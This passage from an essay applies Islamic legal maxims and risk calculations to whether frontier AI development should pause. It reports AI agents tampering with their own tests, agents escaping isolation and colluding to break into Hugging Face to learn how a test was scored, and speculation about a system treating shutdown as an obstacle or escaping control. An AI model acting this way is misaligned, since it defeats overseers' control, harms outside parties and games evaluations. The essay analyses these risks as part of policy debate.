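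Even so, ICESCO did not write the Charter to slow AI down. It denies trying to infringe academic, industrial or commercial liberties, and it calls AI a continuation of Islamic culture's scientific traditions. ICESCO lists the 2017 Asilomar principles among its models. Those principles call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, but ICESCO's outline of the Charter contains nothing comparable. The seven principles that ICESCO (2025) listed when it agreed with SDAIA to put the Charter into practice include reliability and safety, but not planning against such risks.

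### Default permissibility as a check on caution

Kadous (2026), in *Islamic Reflections on Anthropic's Constitution*, applies the maxim to the narrower question of how a chatbot should respond to requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models on what it calls a constitution, a document describing the values it wants them to have. Kadous thinks the document lists many values but gives too little guidance on what to do when they conflict, and that Islamic legal maxims could help.

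Kadous treats the maxim as a tie-breaker for cases where potential harms and benefits are roughly equal. He pairs it with the principle of default permissibility, which he says "pushes back against excessive caution". On this view, a chatbot should help unless someone can point to a specific harm.

One of Kadous's examples is a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses. He wants the model to find out more before it decides, just as a jurist must understand a case before ruling on it. If nothing suggests she is in danger, default permissibility favors answering. If there are real signs that she may hurt herself, and that risk weighs about as much as the value of the information, the maxim favors withholding it.

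A frontier developer could borrow this pairing, though Kadous does not extend it that far. The developer would say that critics must identify a concrete harm, not just general unease about powerful machines. This demand is fair and would exclude some of the vaguer objections to AI, but a critic who describes how a model could help someone make a pathogen has met it.

A presumption in favor of action is riskier when extended from a chatbot's answers to the development of frontier models, because it works best where people can survive being wrong. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a nurse inconveniences her, and one that wrongly answers a suicidal user may lead to their death, but the company can learn from either mistake and correct the model. If a company wrongly goes ahead with a model that escapes control, it may have no later chance to correct anything.

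Kadous also cites a rule from Islamic commercial law (*al-kharaj bi-l-daman*) under which whoever takes the gains from an asset must also bear its losses. He uses it to criticize AI companies that keep the income and leave the costs to the public. No frontier AI company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so under this rule their claim to the profits from taking that risk is doubtful.

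### Al-Qaradawi's rule about imagined harm

Al-Qaradawi offers supporters of development a more quotable rule. In *Fi Fiqh al-Awlawiyyat*, his book on setting priorities, he states the maxim and immediately adds rules to complete it. He writes that people should overlook a small harm for a large benefit, and a passing harm for a lasting benefit, and that they should not abandon an established benefit because of an imagined harm (*wa-la tutrak maslaha muhaqqaqa min ajl mafsada mutawahhama*).

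These rules come at the end of a longer list that mostly applies the familiar tests of rank, size, reach, duration and likelihood. In two relevant entries, al-Qaradawi prefers a certain benefit to a presumed or imagined one, and a strong future benefit to a weak immediate one.

People who quote the rule about imagined harm against a pause tend to need both of its conditions: the harm must be imagined, and the benefit must be *muhaqqaqa*, established. A hospital's present system for reading scans brings an established benefit, but a pause would leave it running. The benefits that a pause would delay, such as a drug that a future model may discover, are at best probable, so the rule gives them the least protection.

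Al-Qaradawi holds benefits to the same standard as harms. Shaham reports that he allowed animal cloning if scientific experts found its benefits real and not imaginary, and if the animals were not harmed. He used the same Arabic word, *mutawahhama*, for the benefits he would not count. Khattab likewise requires inquiry and a fair comparison of gains and losses before a benefit can support a ruling. By that test, a company's promise that its next model will eliminate disease needs as much evidence as a critic's warning that the model will cause human extinction.

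### Whether an AI catastrophe is still an imagined harm

The answer depends partly on what "imagined" means. Legal theorists use the related noun *wahm* for the less likely of two possibilities. In that sense, any harm with less than an even chance of happening is imagined. Neither Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10 percent chance of extinction nor an estimate of 40 percent would then be a reason for restraint.

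Al-Qaradawi cannot have meant this, given how he ruled. He evidently thought a harm could count before it happened and without being probable, provided there was good reason to fear it. He cited the maxim in support of parents' duty to vaccinate their children against polio, although most children who catch polio are never paralyzed. According to Shaham, he also appealed to the Taliban to postpone destroying the Buddha statues in Afghanistan. He thought the doubtful gain was much smaller than the potential harm, which included danger to Muslim minorities living among Buddhists in Southeast Asia. Nobody had yet attacked those minorities because of the statues, and he did not claim that an attack was more likely than not.

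The better test is therefore whether the fear rests on evidence. In a passage that al-Qaradawi quotes, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam says that people know worldly benefits and harms through necessity, experience, custom and sound presumption. If a benefit or harm is unclear, they should look for evidence of it by the same means.

Experience can show some of the steps that might lead to extinction by AI, but not the extinction itself, since nobody would be left to report it. The AI agents that tampered with their own tests in the summer of 2026, which the *Canadian Muslim Journal* mentions, are evidence that capable systems sometimes act against their developers' instructions, but not that such systems could defeat every attempt to stop them. The fear of a catastrophe also rests on the presumption of experts such as Hinton and Bengio, who understand the technology well. Hinton's 10 percent, however, is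 a judgment, not a measured frequency.

Kadous borrows two terms from Islamic law, *ikhtilaf* (legitimate disagreement among qualified people) and *ijma'* (consensus), and applies them by analogy to other fields. He counts the safety of vaccines as a matter of consensus. The risk of extinction from AI looks like a matter of legitimate disagreement, since well-informed people reach very different conclusions. A jurist who accepted the distinction should neither present extinction as an established danger nor dismiss it as a fantasy.

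Catastrophe also includes different kinds of harm. The use of AI to help make a biological weapon is a concrete threat, because the pathogens are known and people have tried to use them. A model that escapes control and kills everyone is more speculative, because it would require several things that nobody has seen happen together. A jurist could find strong evidence for misuse but thin evidence for extinction. Still, there are now grounds for fearing both, so neither is an imagined harm.

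Supporters of development can therefore no longer use al-Qaradawi's rule to dismiss the danger, if they ever could. They have to weigh the danger against the benefits, and Khattab gives them some support because he counts a harm only if it is manifest or outweighs the benefit. They can accept that the danger is real and argue that the benefits outweigh it.

If frontier developers cannot tell whether the benefit or the harm is greater, another passage in al-Qaradawi's book counts against them. In it, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam compares the jurist to a doctor, who must hold off on a treatment until it is clear whether it will do more good than harm. Kadous's presumption in favor of action applies before anyone has identified a serious harm, but the doctor has already identified one, and developers now seem closer to his position.

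### Forgone cures

A supporter of development can also use the maxim to argue against stopping, because curing disease counts as averting harm and stopping would leave patients to die. Al-Qaradawi's rulings on vaccination and the human genome provide a precedent for this argument. The supporter can add that people will certainly die of disease, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen.

The contrast is powerful but slightly misleading. The deaths are certain, but stronger AI might not prevent them. When al-Qaradawi endorsed polio vaccination, doctors already knew that the vaccine worked. Nobody yet knows which diseases a more capable model would help cure, or how much sooner than existing tools would. An advocate of restraint can accept that some patients would probably die because of a pause and still insist that the losses on both sides are uncertain.

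The advocate can also appeal to al-Qaradawi's limits on harming some people to cure others. He held that one may not prevent a harm by inflicting an equal or greater one. Shaham explains that he therefore let a living donor give a kidney, but not an eye, a hand or a leg, because losing one of those would disable the donor. This limit applied even though the donor was willing and the recipient was in need. The people an AI catastrophe would kill have not volunteered, so the needs of the sick seem an even weaker reason to endanger them.

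Khattab quotes an even stricter standard from Fakhr al-Din al-Razi for when an army may shoot at an enemy sheltering behind Muslim captives. Al-Razi would accept the captives' deaths only if the benefit is necessary, certain and universal. If the soldiers are not sure that holding back would mean defeat, they may not shoot. New medicines are necessary for some patients, but their benefit is not certain and would not reach everyone.

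Like the comparison with the sinking ship, both of these are weak because they involve certain harm, whereas training a model creates only a chance of death. A donor who gives up an eye is sure to lose it, and soldiers who shoot at captives know they will kill some. The rules about donors and captives give a reason to keep the chance of death very low, especially without consent, but they don't specify how low. Without estimates of the losses from pausing and from continuing, neither side can show that the other is choosing the greater harm.

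### Dependence on other people's systems

Another argument for continuing development is specific to Muslim societies. *The Islamic world should establish a Fatwa Council for AI*, a 2025 opinion article in The National, warns that Muslims who do not build their own models will "inherit the blind spots of someone else's code". It says more than 89 percent of AI training data comes from English-language sources. The results it lists include facial recognition that misidentifies women in hijab and credit-scoring models that Islamic banks struggle to use because the models assume interest-based lending.

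ICESCO shares the concern. Its director-general predicted that the Islamic world would receive only 2 percent of AI's global benefits by 2030. The figure is shaky, since the same document elsewhere calls it the Islamic world's contribution to the AI market and says it came from estimates several years old. But the concern does not depend on the exact number. AbuTaleb and colleagues also want Muslim societies to train their own large models.

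Al-Qaradawi's rulings suggest how a jurist could turn this worry into a duty. Shaham reports that al-Qaradawi allowed Muslims in the West to take part in politics, citing the rule that whatever is necessary for fulfilling a duty is itself a duty. If they could not protect their livelihoods and achieve their aims without taking part, they had to do it. By the same reasoning, if Muslims cannot protect their religion and rights without their own AI, they have to build it. Such a duty would go beyond what Resolution 258 provides and would count against abstaining altogether.

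Making AI that serves Muslims well would not require building AI more capable than today's. A bank in Kuala Lumpur needs a model trained on Islamic finance, and a woman in hijab needs facial recognition trained on pictures of women like her. Better data would help both more than a more capable model would. Under a pause, Muslim countries could keep developing such systems up to the present frontier. They might even catch up, because the leading companies would have to stop.

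The argument from dependence is much stronger against Muslims abstaining alone. If Muslim countries stopped while companies elsewhere kept building stronger models, those countries would fall further behind and might be hardly any safer. An advocate of a pause should concede this and argue for one that binds the leading developers, wherever they are.

A supporter may reply that dependence can become permanent if foreign companies set the technical standards and hold most of the data and computers. Dependence would then be a lasting harm to religion, the first of the five necessities. This is possible, but owning a model would not protect a country from a catastrophe that began in someone else's laboratory.

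Al-Qaradawi's account of the truce of Hudaybiyya also supports patience. The Prophet accepted terms that at first looked humiliating, even letting the Meccans strike the words "Messenger of God" from beside his name in the treaty, and in return gained time to spread his message. Al-Qaradawi takes this as an example of putting essential and future benefits ahead of matters of form. Muslim countries that temporarily accepted inferior technology for the sake of safety could cite the same example, provided that waiting brought them a real benefit.

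### When the conditions require a halt

Continued development under conditions can include a pause, because the conditions can require a developer to stop. Suppose a company builds a model to speed up drug discovery, and the model designs promising drugs. In testing, it also gives untrained people usable help in making a dangerous pathogen, and testers keep finding ways around the safeguards.

The model has a lawful purpose and brings a real benefit, but it fails the condition on security, so the company may not release it to the public. The company should first look for a way to keep the benefit without the threat, perhaps by letting a few vetted scientists use the model on isolated computers. If the model breaks out of those computers, it also violates the Riyadh Charter's principle of human control, and even that limited use is unacceptable. Because the Academy applied its conditions to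 development, the company should not train a stronger version by the same methods until it has solved the problem.

If every leading company had the same problem, all of them would have to pause until they met the stated conditions. A jurist could reach that conclusion from Resolution 258 without giving harm special priority. The pause would not reverse the original ruling that AI is permissible, because a conditional permission lapses when a condition fails and returns when someone meets it.

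Al-Qaradawi's rulings on politics contain a useful model of conditional participation. According to Shaham, he allowed Muslims to work for a government that does not apply Islamic law if they have real power to reduce evil there, if the government is not extremely oppressive, and if they can resist clear violations of Islamic values, resigning if they must. They must also periodically review whether their achievements justify continuing. An engineer at a frontier AI company could similarly ask whether she has any real influence over safety, and what discovery would make her leave. A company's conditions for continuing development have no effect if no result could make it stop.

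The two positions still differ about what to do before there is evidence about a model's safety. In the usual form of conditional development, a company trains a model, tests it and stops if it fails, whereas a pause requires the company to wait until it has good reason to think the model will pass. Training first is reasonable when testers can find the harm and engineers can fix it, as with a tendency to give bad medical advice. But if a model could escape during testing, the test may come too late, so supporters of conditional development who take that danger seriously should want developers to meet the conditions before training begins.

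## Weighing medical and economic benefits against an uncertain catastrophe

Nobody knows whether stronger AI would kill anyone or cure anyone. A jurist has to decide how much evidence each possibility needs before it counts, and then how to weigh a small chance that everyone dies against a larger chance of saving some people.

### Acting on probability

Ibn 'Abd al-Salam held that most worldly decisions rest on probability. He adds in *al-Fawa'id* that very few rest on doubt or mere supposition, such as how jurists sometimes settle a child's paternity. But he says that scrupulousness (*wara'*), the pious habit of avoiding whatever might be wrong, rests mostly on suppositions. A remote fear is therefore a poor reason for a ruling that binds everyone, though it may be a good reason for one devout person to hold back.

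Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i report that jurists agree they can rule without certainty. If a man has been missing so long that he is probably dead, a judge may end the marriage and let his wife remarry, although he could still be alive. A pregnant woman may end the pregnancy if a trustworthy doctor tells her that continuing it will kill her, although the doctor could be wrong. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i also record a rule against relying on supposition, so a passing fear cannot create or cancel a ruling.

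Ibn 'Abd al-Salam leaves somewhat more room for fears of this kind. He writes that when people suppose there is a harm, and no benefit outweighs it, they take precautions against it. His verb shares a root with *mutawahhama*, al-Qaradawi's word for the imagined harms that should not count. Both can be right, since al-Qaradawi was protecting established benefits and Ibn 'Abd al-Salam was describing cases with no such benefit at stake. But Ibn 'Abd al-Salam also says that people should take care to secure a supposed benefit when no harm outweighs it. Neither rule settles the case of frontier AI, where both a serious benefit and a serious harm are possible.

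He also judges people by what they believed when they acted. Someone who does what he thinks is a grave wrong loses his standing as a witness, even if the act turns out to be beneficial. Someone who does harm believing it to be a benefit commits no sin, but may have to pay for the damage. The first rule would apply to an engineer who released a model she thought would probably kill people, even if the model turned out to be safe. It is less clear that the rule would apply if she had put the risk at 10 percent.

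### Al-Shatibi on rare and frequent harm

In *al-Muwafaqat*, al-Shatibi asks when the chance of harm makes a lawful act unlawful. A man may not dig a well just inside a dark doorway, because somebody is sure to fall in. He may dig one where people hardly ever fall in. Selling weapons to an enemy in wartime, or grapes to a winemaker, will probably lead to harm, and al-Shatibi treats that harm as if it were certain.

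Jurists disagree about whether to forbid an act that leads to harm often, but not in most cases. The standard example is a kind of credit sale that people often use to disguise a loan at interest. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, forbade such sales as a precaution. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, allowed them because the sale is lawful in itself and the buyer may be honest.

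Al-Shatibi lets people ignore rare harm because no worldly benefit is free of it. Judges, for example, convict on the word of witnesses, although witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes. If that possibility were enough to exclude testimony, courts could not work.

When al-Shatibi wrote about rare harms, he was describing acts that people repeat. After a thousand wells have been dug, a town knows roughly how often someone falls in. Nobody can count human extinctions this way, and there would have been none so far whether the danger from AI was large or small. A developer therefore could not show that extinction is a rare harm in al-Shatibi's sense by pointing out that it has never happened.

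Al-Shatibi would also have to decide whether to judge each model release separately or the practice of releasing them as a whole. Suppose a new generation of models appears every year and each carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Each release on its own looks like a well in a quiet spot, but over thirty years the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

His categories also depend only on how often harm follows, so a well that may drown one person and an experiment that may kill everyone fall into the same class if the chances are equal. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's rule, that the strength of evidence people need varies with how much is at stake, is better suited to catastrophe. It gives no number, but it means that a chance of harm too small to stop someone from digging a well might be large enough to stop the experiment.

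### Al-Ghazali's human shields

Al-Ghazali set the strictest standard in this area. Mtupah (1990), in *The Theory of al-Masalih al-Mursalah in Islamic Law*, explains that al-Ghazali would act on a benefit without specific scriptural support only if it was essential (protecting one of the five necessities), decisive (certain) and total (concerning the whole community).

Al-Ghazali's own illustration, in his book of legal theory *al-Mustasfa*, is an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives. If the defenders shoot, they will kill innocent captives, and al-Ghazali admits that no text allows this. If they hold back, the enemy will conquer the country and kill everyone, including the captives. He concludes that they may shoot, because the law aims to minimize killing and the captives would die in any case.

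Small changes to the case reverse the ruling. If the enemy is in a fortress behind a single Muslim captive, the defenders must not shoot, because they can survive without taking the fortress. They also must not shoot if they only suspect that the enemy would overrun them. Al-Ghazali does accept a presumption close to certainty, explaining that the lives of particular individuals weigh little against a danger that is so great and threatens everyone.

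Others were less demanding. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i require only that there be no other way to drive the enemy off. In *al-Fawa'id*, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam lists harms that an accompanying benefit can make lawful. He includes killing women and children whom the enemy uses as shields, and he does not mention certainty there.

### How much certainty a pause needs

An opponent of a pause could argue from al-Ghazali's standard that stopping AI development has no specific support in scripture, so it must rest on a general benefit that is certain or nearly so. Even Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction is far below that standard, so on this argument governments may not impose a pause.

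The argument moves too quickly from killing captives to stopping a research project. Al-Ghazali wanted near-certainty because the archers would be killing innocent people themselves, and for nothing if they were mistaken. A mistaken pause would cost companies money and delay their work.

The same is true of *May One Commit Lesser Harm to Prevent Greater Harm?*, a fatwa by the contemporary jurist Irshaad Sedick. He cites Ibn Daqiq al-'Id (d. 1302) for the view that someone who is *certain* that one of two harms will occur should avoid the greater. But Sedick was asked whether one may deliberately harm or kill an innocent person to protect others, as in the trolley problem, and it is natural to require certainty before allowing that.

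A decision by 'Umar ibn al-Khattab, the second caliph, is a closer precedent for milder precautions. He was leading a party to Syria when he learned that plague had broken out there. His advisers disagreed about whether to continue, and some argued against abandoning a journey they had begun for God's sake. 'Umar turned back. When Abu 'Ubayda, his commander in Syria, asked whether he was running away from God's decree, 'Umar answered that he was running from one decree of God to another. A companion then recalled that the Prophet had told people not to enter a land where they heard there was plague.

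'Umar could not have known that any particular man in his party would fall ill. Turning back meant abandoning their journey but hurt nobody, so good evidence of danger was enough to justify it. The comparison with AI is limited because plague had already killed people in Syria, whereas nobody has died in an AI takeover.

Ansari and Zainudin (2013) argue in *The Islamic perspective of applicability of the precautionary principle in international trade* that principles of Islamic law support the precautionary principle for genetically modified food. Under that principle, governments may act against a serious threat before scientists have settled whether it is real. A country that rejects modified maize can usually buy ordinary maize, but if a pause on frontier AI stops a future model from producing a new cancer drug, patients may have no substitute.

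Those patients are the main reason to doubt that a pause is as mild as turning back from Syria. Defenders of a pause can reply that disease, not the pause, would kill them, and that on Ibn 'Ashur's distinction, withholding something people never had does not harm them. This reply is less convincing when a government forbids someone else to make the drug. The government is then like a governor who stops a grain caravan on its way to a hungry town. If he fears that the caravan is carrying plague, he may be right to stop it, but he has a duty to give the town better evidence than 'Umar had to give his companions, and that duty grows each day the caravan waits.

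Ibn 'Abd al-Salam similarly says that, in worldly matters, people with authority over others should be content with enough for themselves but must seek whatever is best for those in their charge, even when only half a date is at stake. A government therefore can't give up patients' chances as freely as a pious man gives up his own comforts. It would need evidence between supposition and near-certainty to justify a pause, and the more deaths the pause would cause, the stronger that evidence must be.

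### Evidence about the catastrophe

#### Expert estimates

The *Canadian Muslim Journal* took Hinton's figure of roughly 10 percent from the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The main speaker was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member who helped invent the method used to train chatbots to give useful answers. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He rated the danger that AI would take over as high for the next three years, and as significant even for the next six to twelve months, because AI systems may start doing AI research themselves and compress years of progress into months.

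The editorial gives no method for either man's estimate. Christiano's remark about how people will die could be true even if the chance of dying from AI were below one half. Heart disease and cancer each cause about a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so AI would only need to be somewhat more likely than either. Christiano also stressed that the outcome is not inevitable.

An AI takeover and human extinction are different events, but people who quote probabilities for them often confuse the two. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent. A jurist would want to distinguish these outcomes. Living under machine control would gravely harm religion and intellect, but people who are still alive might one day escape it.

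In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and they answered in autumn 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now.

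For *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) brought together 169 people in 2022, about half of them experts on various dangers and half "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a few months or years. The participants spent months trading arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but this hardly brought the two groups closer together. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

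These numbers record what informed people believe about the danger, but they do not measure it. A doctor who tells a pregnant woman that she will die can draw on the records of earlier patients, and other doctors can check his predictions. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinctions, and skill at predicting next year's elections may or may not carry over to predicting them.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

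In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that more than a thousand agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that several hundred of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

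This incident is much better evidence than an estimate, because it happened and investigators could examine what the agents had done. It shows that capable agents can get around the barriers between them, cooperate on something their developer did not authorize, and damage the interests of people outside the company. Before such cases, a jurist might have dismissed each of these steps as supposition.

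It is weak evidence of extinction, because the agents were trying to get information about a test, and nothing in these findings suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone. According to the *Canadian Muslim Journal*, Christiano worries that a far more capable system might treat a shutdown switch as one more obstacle to its task. That would be the same kind of behavior with a much worse result, but any claim that one leads to the other is still an inference.

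Ibn 'Abd al-Salam allows some inferences of this kind. He distinguishes present harms from expected ones. Killing a dangerous animal while it attacks averts a present harm, whereas killing it beforehand averts an expected one. Long experience of dangerous animals such as scorpions makes that expectation reasonable. Experience of AI agents is short, and each generation differs from the last, so the break-in supports precautions against further break-ins more firmly than it supports any particular estimate of extinction risk.

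### Evidence about the benefits

#### Medicine

The best evidence for medical AI concerns systems that hospitals could keep using during a pause. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with help from AI. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists using AI detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always good, since some would never have caused trouble. But Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that slightly fewer women in the AI-supported group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, 1.55 per thousand against 1.76. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

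AI has also begun to help develop drugs. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI tools had helped to choose its target and design the molecule. In the trial, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug prolongs life.

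Neither result needed AI stronger than today's. The screening program only reads mammograms, and the company behind rentosertib used specialized tools that are several years old. The drug now needs larger trials, in which doctors have to wait to see how patients do. A more capable model could not shorten that wait, though it might suggest better drugs to test.

A pause would therefore delay the benefits with the least evidence. These include AI systems that could run whole programs of medical research, or find treatments for diseases that scientists have been unable to treat. These hopes are reasonable, given how quickly AI has improved at mathematics and programming. But most drugs that enter human trials fail, and nobody has measured how much a stronger model would change that.

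#### The economy

The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centers had so far raised the United States' gross domestic product by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when the accompanying stock market boom was included. He found the evidence that AI had made workers more productive debatable, and thought any such gains were not large.

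Most of the gain so far comes from building and paying for AI rather than from using it. A pause would put some of that gain at risk, because companies build data centers partly to train stronger models, but they would still need computers to run the existing ones. American output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so 0.6 percent is about $190 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, losing the whole $190 billion would be as bad as roughly 15,000 deaths.

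Many jurists would dislike the conversion, since they rank life above property. But it suggests that the present economic gains are small compared with the medical benefits people hope for. If stronger AI made economies grow several times faster, the loss from waiting would be far larger, and for poor countries it would include food, clean water and medicine. We can't tell from Furman's figures whether that will happen.

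### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a one-year pause would delay treatments that would otherwise have saved 6 million lives. This is a generous assumption. About 60 million people die each year, so stronger AI would have to prevent one death in ten. Suppose also that 8.2 billion people are alive, and that the pause lowers the chance of extinction by some amount *r*. The pause saves as many lives as it costs, on average, when

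*r* × 8.2 billion = 6 million.

This gives an *r* of about 0.073 percentage points, or 1 in 1,370. If the pause lowered the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, its benefits would outweigh its harms.

On the extra-weight reading, a jurist who counts harm double (*k* = 2) would halve the figure, to about 0.037 points. But this assumes that extinction is a harm and the delayed treatments are only a lost benefit. If curing disease also counts as averting harm, because lives are at stake on both sides, the jurist has to double both sides, so the extra weight cancels out and the figure returns to 0.073.

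Other assumptions make more difference.

| Change to the assumptions | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.073 |
| Half of the delayed treatments do not need stronger AI | 0.037 |
| Count years of life: patients would gain 10 each, and people lose 40 each in an extinction | 0.018 |
| The pause lasts five years and costs 6 million lives in each | 0.37 |
| Stronger AI would prevent every death for a year (60 million) | 0.73 |
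| 100 billion future people count equally with the living | 0.0055 |

Apart from the row on future people, the figures range from about 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 137. Whether a pause could achieve any of them depends on how large the danger is to begin with.

| Chance of extinction without a pause | Share of that risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|
| 10 percent (Hinton) | 0.7 percent |
| 5 percent (median in Grace and colleagues) | 1.5 percent |
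| 3 percent (experts in Karger and colleagues) | 2.4 percent |
| 0.38 percent (superforecasters in Karger and colleagues) | 19 percent |
| 0.05 percent | More than all of it |

These estimates cover different periods and somewhat different outcomes, so the comparison is rough. Still, a pause would be justified on Hinton's estimate even if it removed only a tiny part of the risk, while on the superforecasters' estimate it would have to remove nearly a fifth within a year. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 1 in 2,000 should reject the pause even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

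The calculation assumes that a pause would lower the risk, which many critics of a pause deny. If it did not, the patients would have died for nothing. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam reasoned similarly about soldiers. He admired courage in war but held that a fighter who knows he will be killed without harming the enemy must retreat.

When the benefit and the harm are close to equal, the estimates are too rough to show which is greater. Reading the maxim as a tie-breaker does not help, because people may die whether or not frontier AI development pauses.

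#### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and Islamic law has a famous precedent for taking them into account. When Muslim armies conquered Iraq, many soldiers expected 'Umar to divide its farmland among them. He refused because those who came afterward would find nothing left, and he cited the Qur'an's mention of "those who came after them" (59:10). The land stayed with its farmers, and the tax on it supported the community for generations.

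'Umar gave up a certain benefit to living soldiers for the sake of people not yet born. But he assumed those people would be born, and asked only how well they would live. Extinction would leave nobody to suffer the loss, so it is less clear that future people have a claim. It helps somewhat that lineage is one of the five necessities, because this gives jurists a reason to want human generations to continue, whether or not any particular unborn person has a claim.

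If 100 billion future people count as much as the living, the pause needs to lower the risk by only 0.0055 percentage points, or 1 in 18,000. If there might be trillions of future people, almost any reduction would justify it. An advocate of a pause should be wary of relying on trillions, because the argument then depends much more on a guess about the distant future than on anything people know about AI.

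### What economists and philosophers have calculated

#### Charles Jones on growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In a simple version of his model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop whenever they like and keep their higher incomes. He assumes that a year of life is worth six times a person's annual spending.

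The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose first that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. After *T* years, the value of carrying on is the chance of survival times the value of life at the new income:

*e*^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*).

This is greatest when *T* is 40. By then people are about 55 times richer, and there has been a one in three chance that everyone would die.

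If extra money loses its value faster, so that the second doubling of income adds only half as much well-being as the first, people should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up by 57 percent. This modest change in how much people care about being rich lowers the total risk they should accept from a third to about 4 percent.

The faster decline in the value of extra income is closer to the jurists' ranking of interests. A family's first gains in income buy food and shelter, later gains make life easier, and gains beyond that mostly buy refinements. Someone who accepts that ranking has good reason to reject a one-in-three chance of extinction when the gain is mostly luxuries.

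Jones finds that extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Suppose a person faces a 1 percent chance of dying each year and also cares 1 percent less about each year further off. Her future is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of life. If AI halved her chance of dying, her future would be worth about 67. She would accept up to a 25 percent risk of immediate death for that gain, since three quarters of 67 is about 50. The medical case for continuing AI development is therefore much stronger than the case from wealth.

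But that comparison is between having advanced AI and never having it, so it overstates what people would lose by waiting a year. Jones also supports spending heavily on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. If the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as great, he argues, a comparable effort could be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations.

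#### Nick Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He considers only people now alive, who would otherwise die in about forty years on average. If superintelligence could keep them as healthy as they were at twenty, they might live for about 1,400 years. Even with a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, their average life expectancy would then be slightly longer than it is now.

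Bostrom's premise would make waiting much more harmful, because everyone who died during a pause would lose centuries of life. But everyone who died in a catastrophe would lose centuries too, so the years lost per person don't affect the comparison. If 60 million people die during a year's delay, the pause must lower the risk of catastrophe by 60 million out of 8.2 billion, or 0.73 percentage points, to save as many lives on average as it loses. (The exact figure is a little lower, because patients gain from the treatments only if no catastrophe comes first.) This reduction is ten times the one needed to offset 6 million deaths, but a year of productive safety research might still achieve it if the risk was high to begin with.

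Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, when researchers can study the system that poses the danger. This pause would come much later than one that stops developers at today's level, and his advice is of little use if the system could escape before its developers deploy it. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

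A Muslim jurist might also question whether ordinary death is a disease for medicine to abolish. In one hadith the Prophet tells people to seek treatment, because God has made a remedy for every disease except old age. The hadith encourages medical research but suggests it has a limit. A jurist who read it this way would count cures for malaria and cancer among the benefits of stronger AI, but not a life of 1,400 years, and would return to roughly the first break-even figure.

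Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations because he wants to know what would be best for people who already exist. 'Umar's decision about the land of Iraq suggests that a government should consider future generations too.

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

If future people count, expected-value calculations can justify almost anything that lowers the risk of extinction, however slightly. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. A one-year pause that led to 6 million deaths would be justified if it lowered the risk by 0.00000006 percentage points, which is far too little for anyone to detect.

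Jurists have good reasons to reject this reasoning. They usually ask whether there is enough evidence for a harm before they weigh it. Under the rule that supposition carries no weight, they disregard a one in a billion chance that nobody can support with evidence. Multiplication skips this step, so any harm can count if someone describes it as large enough. By this reasoning, farming would be unlawful if a plow had a one in a billion chance of releasing a plague that ended humanity. The reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion equally well, since a pause might have a one in a billion chance of *causing* extinction by some route nobody has thought of.

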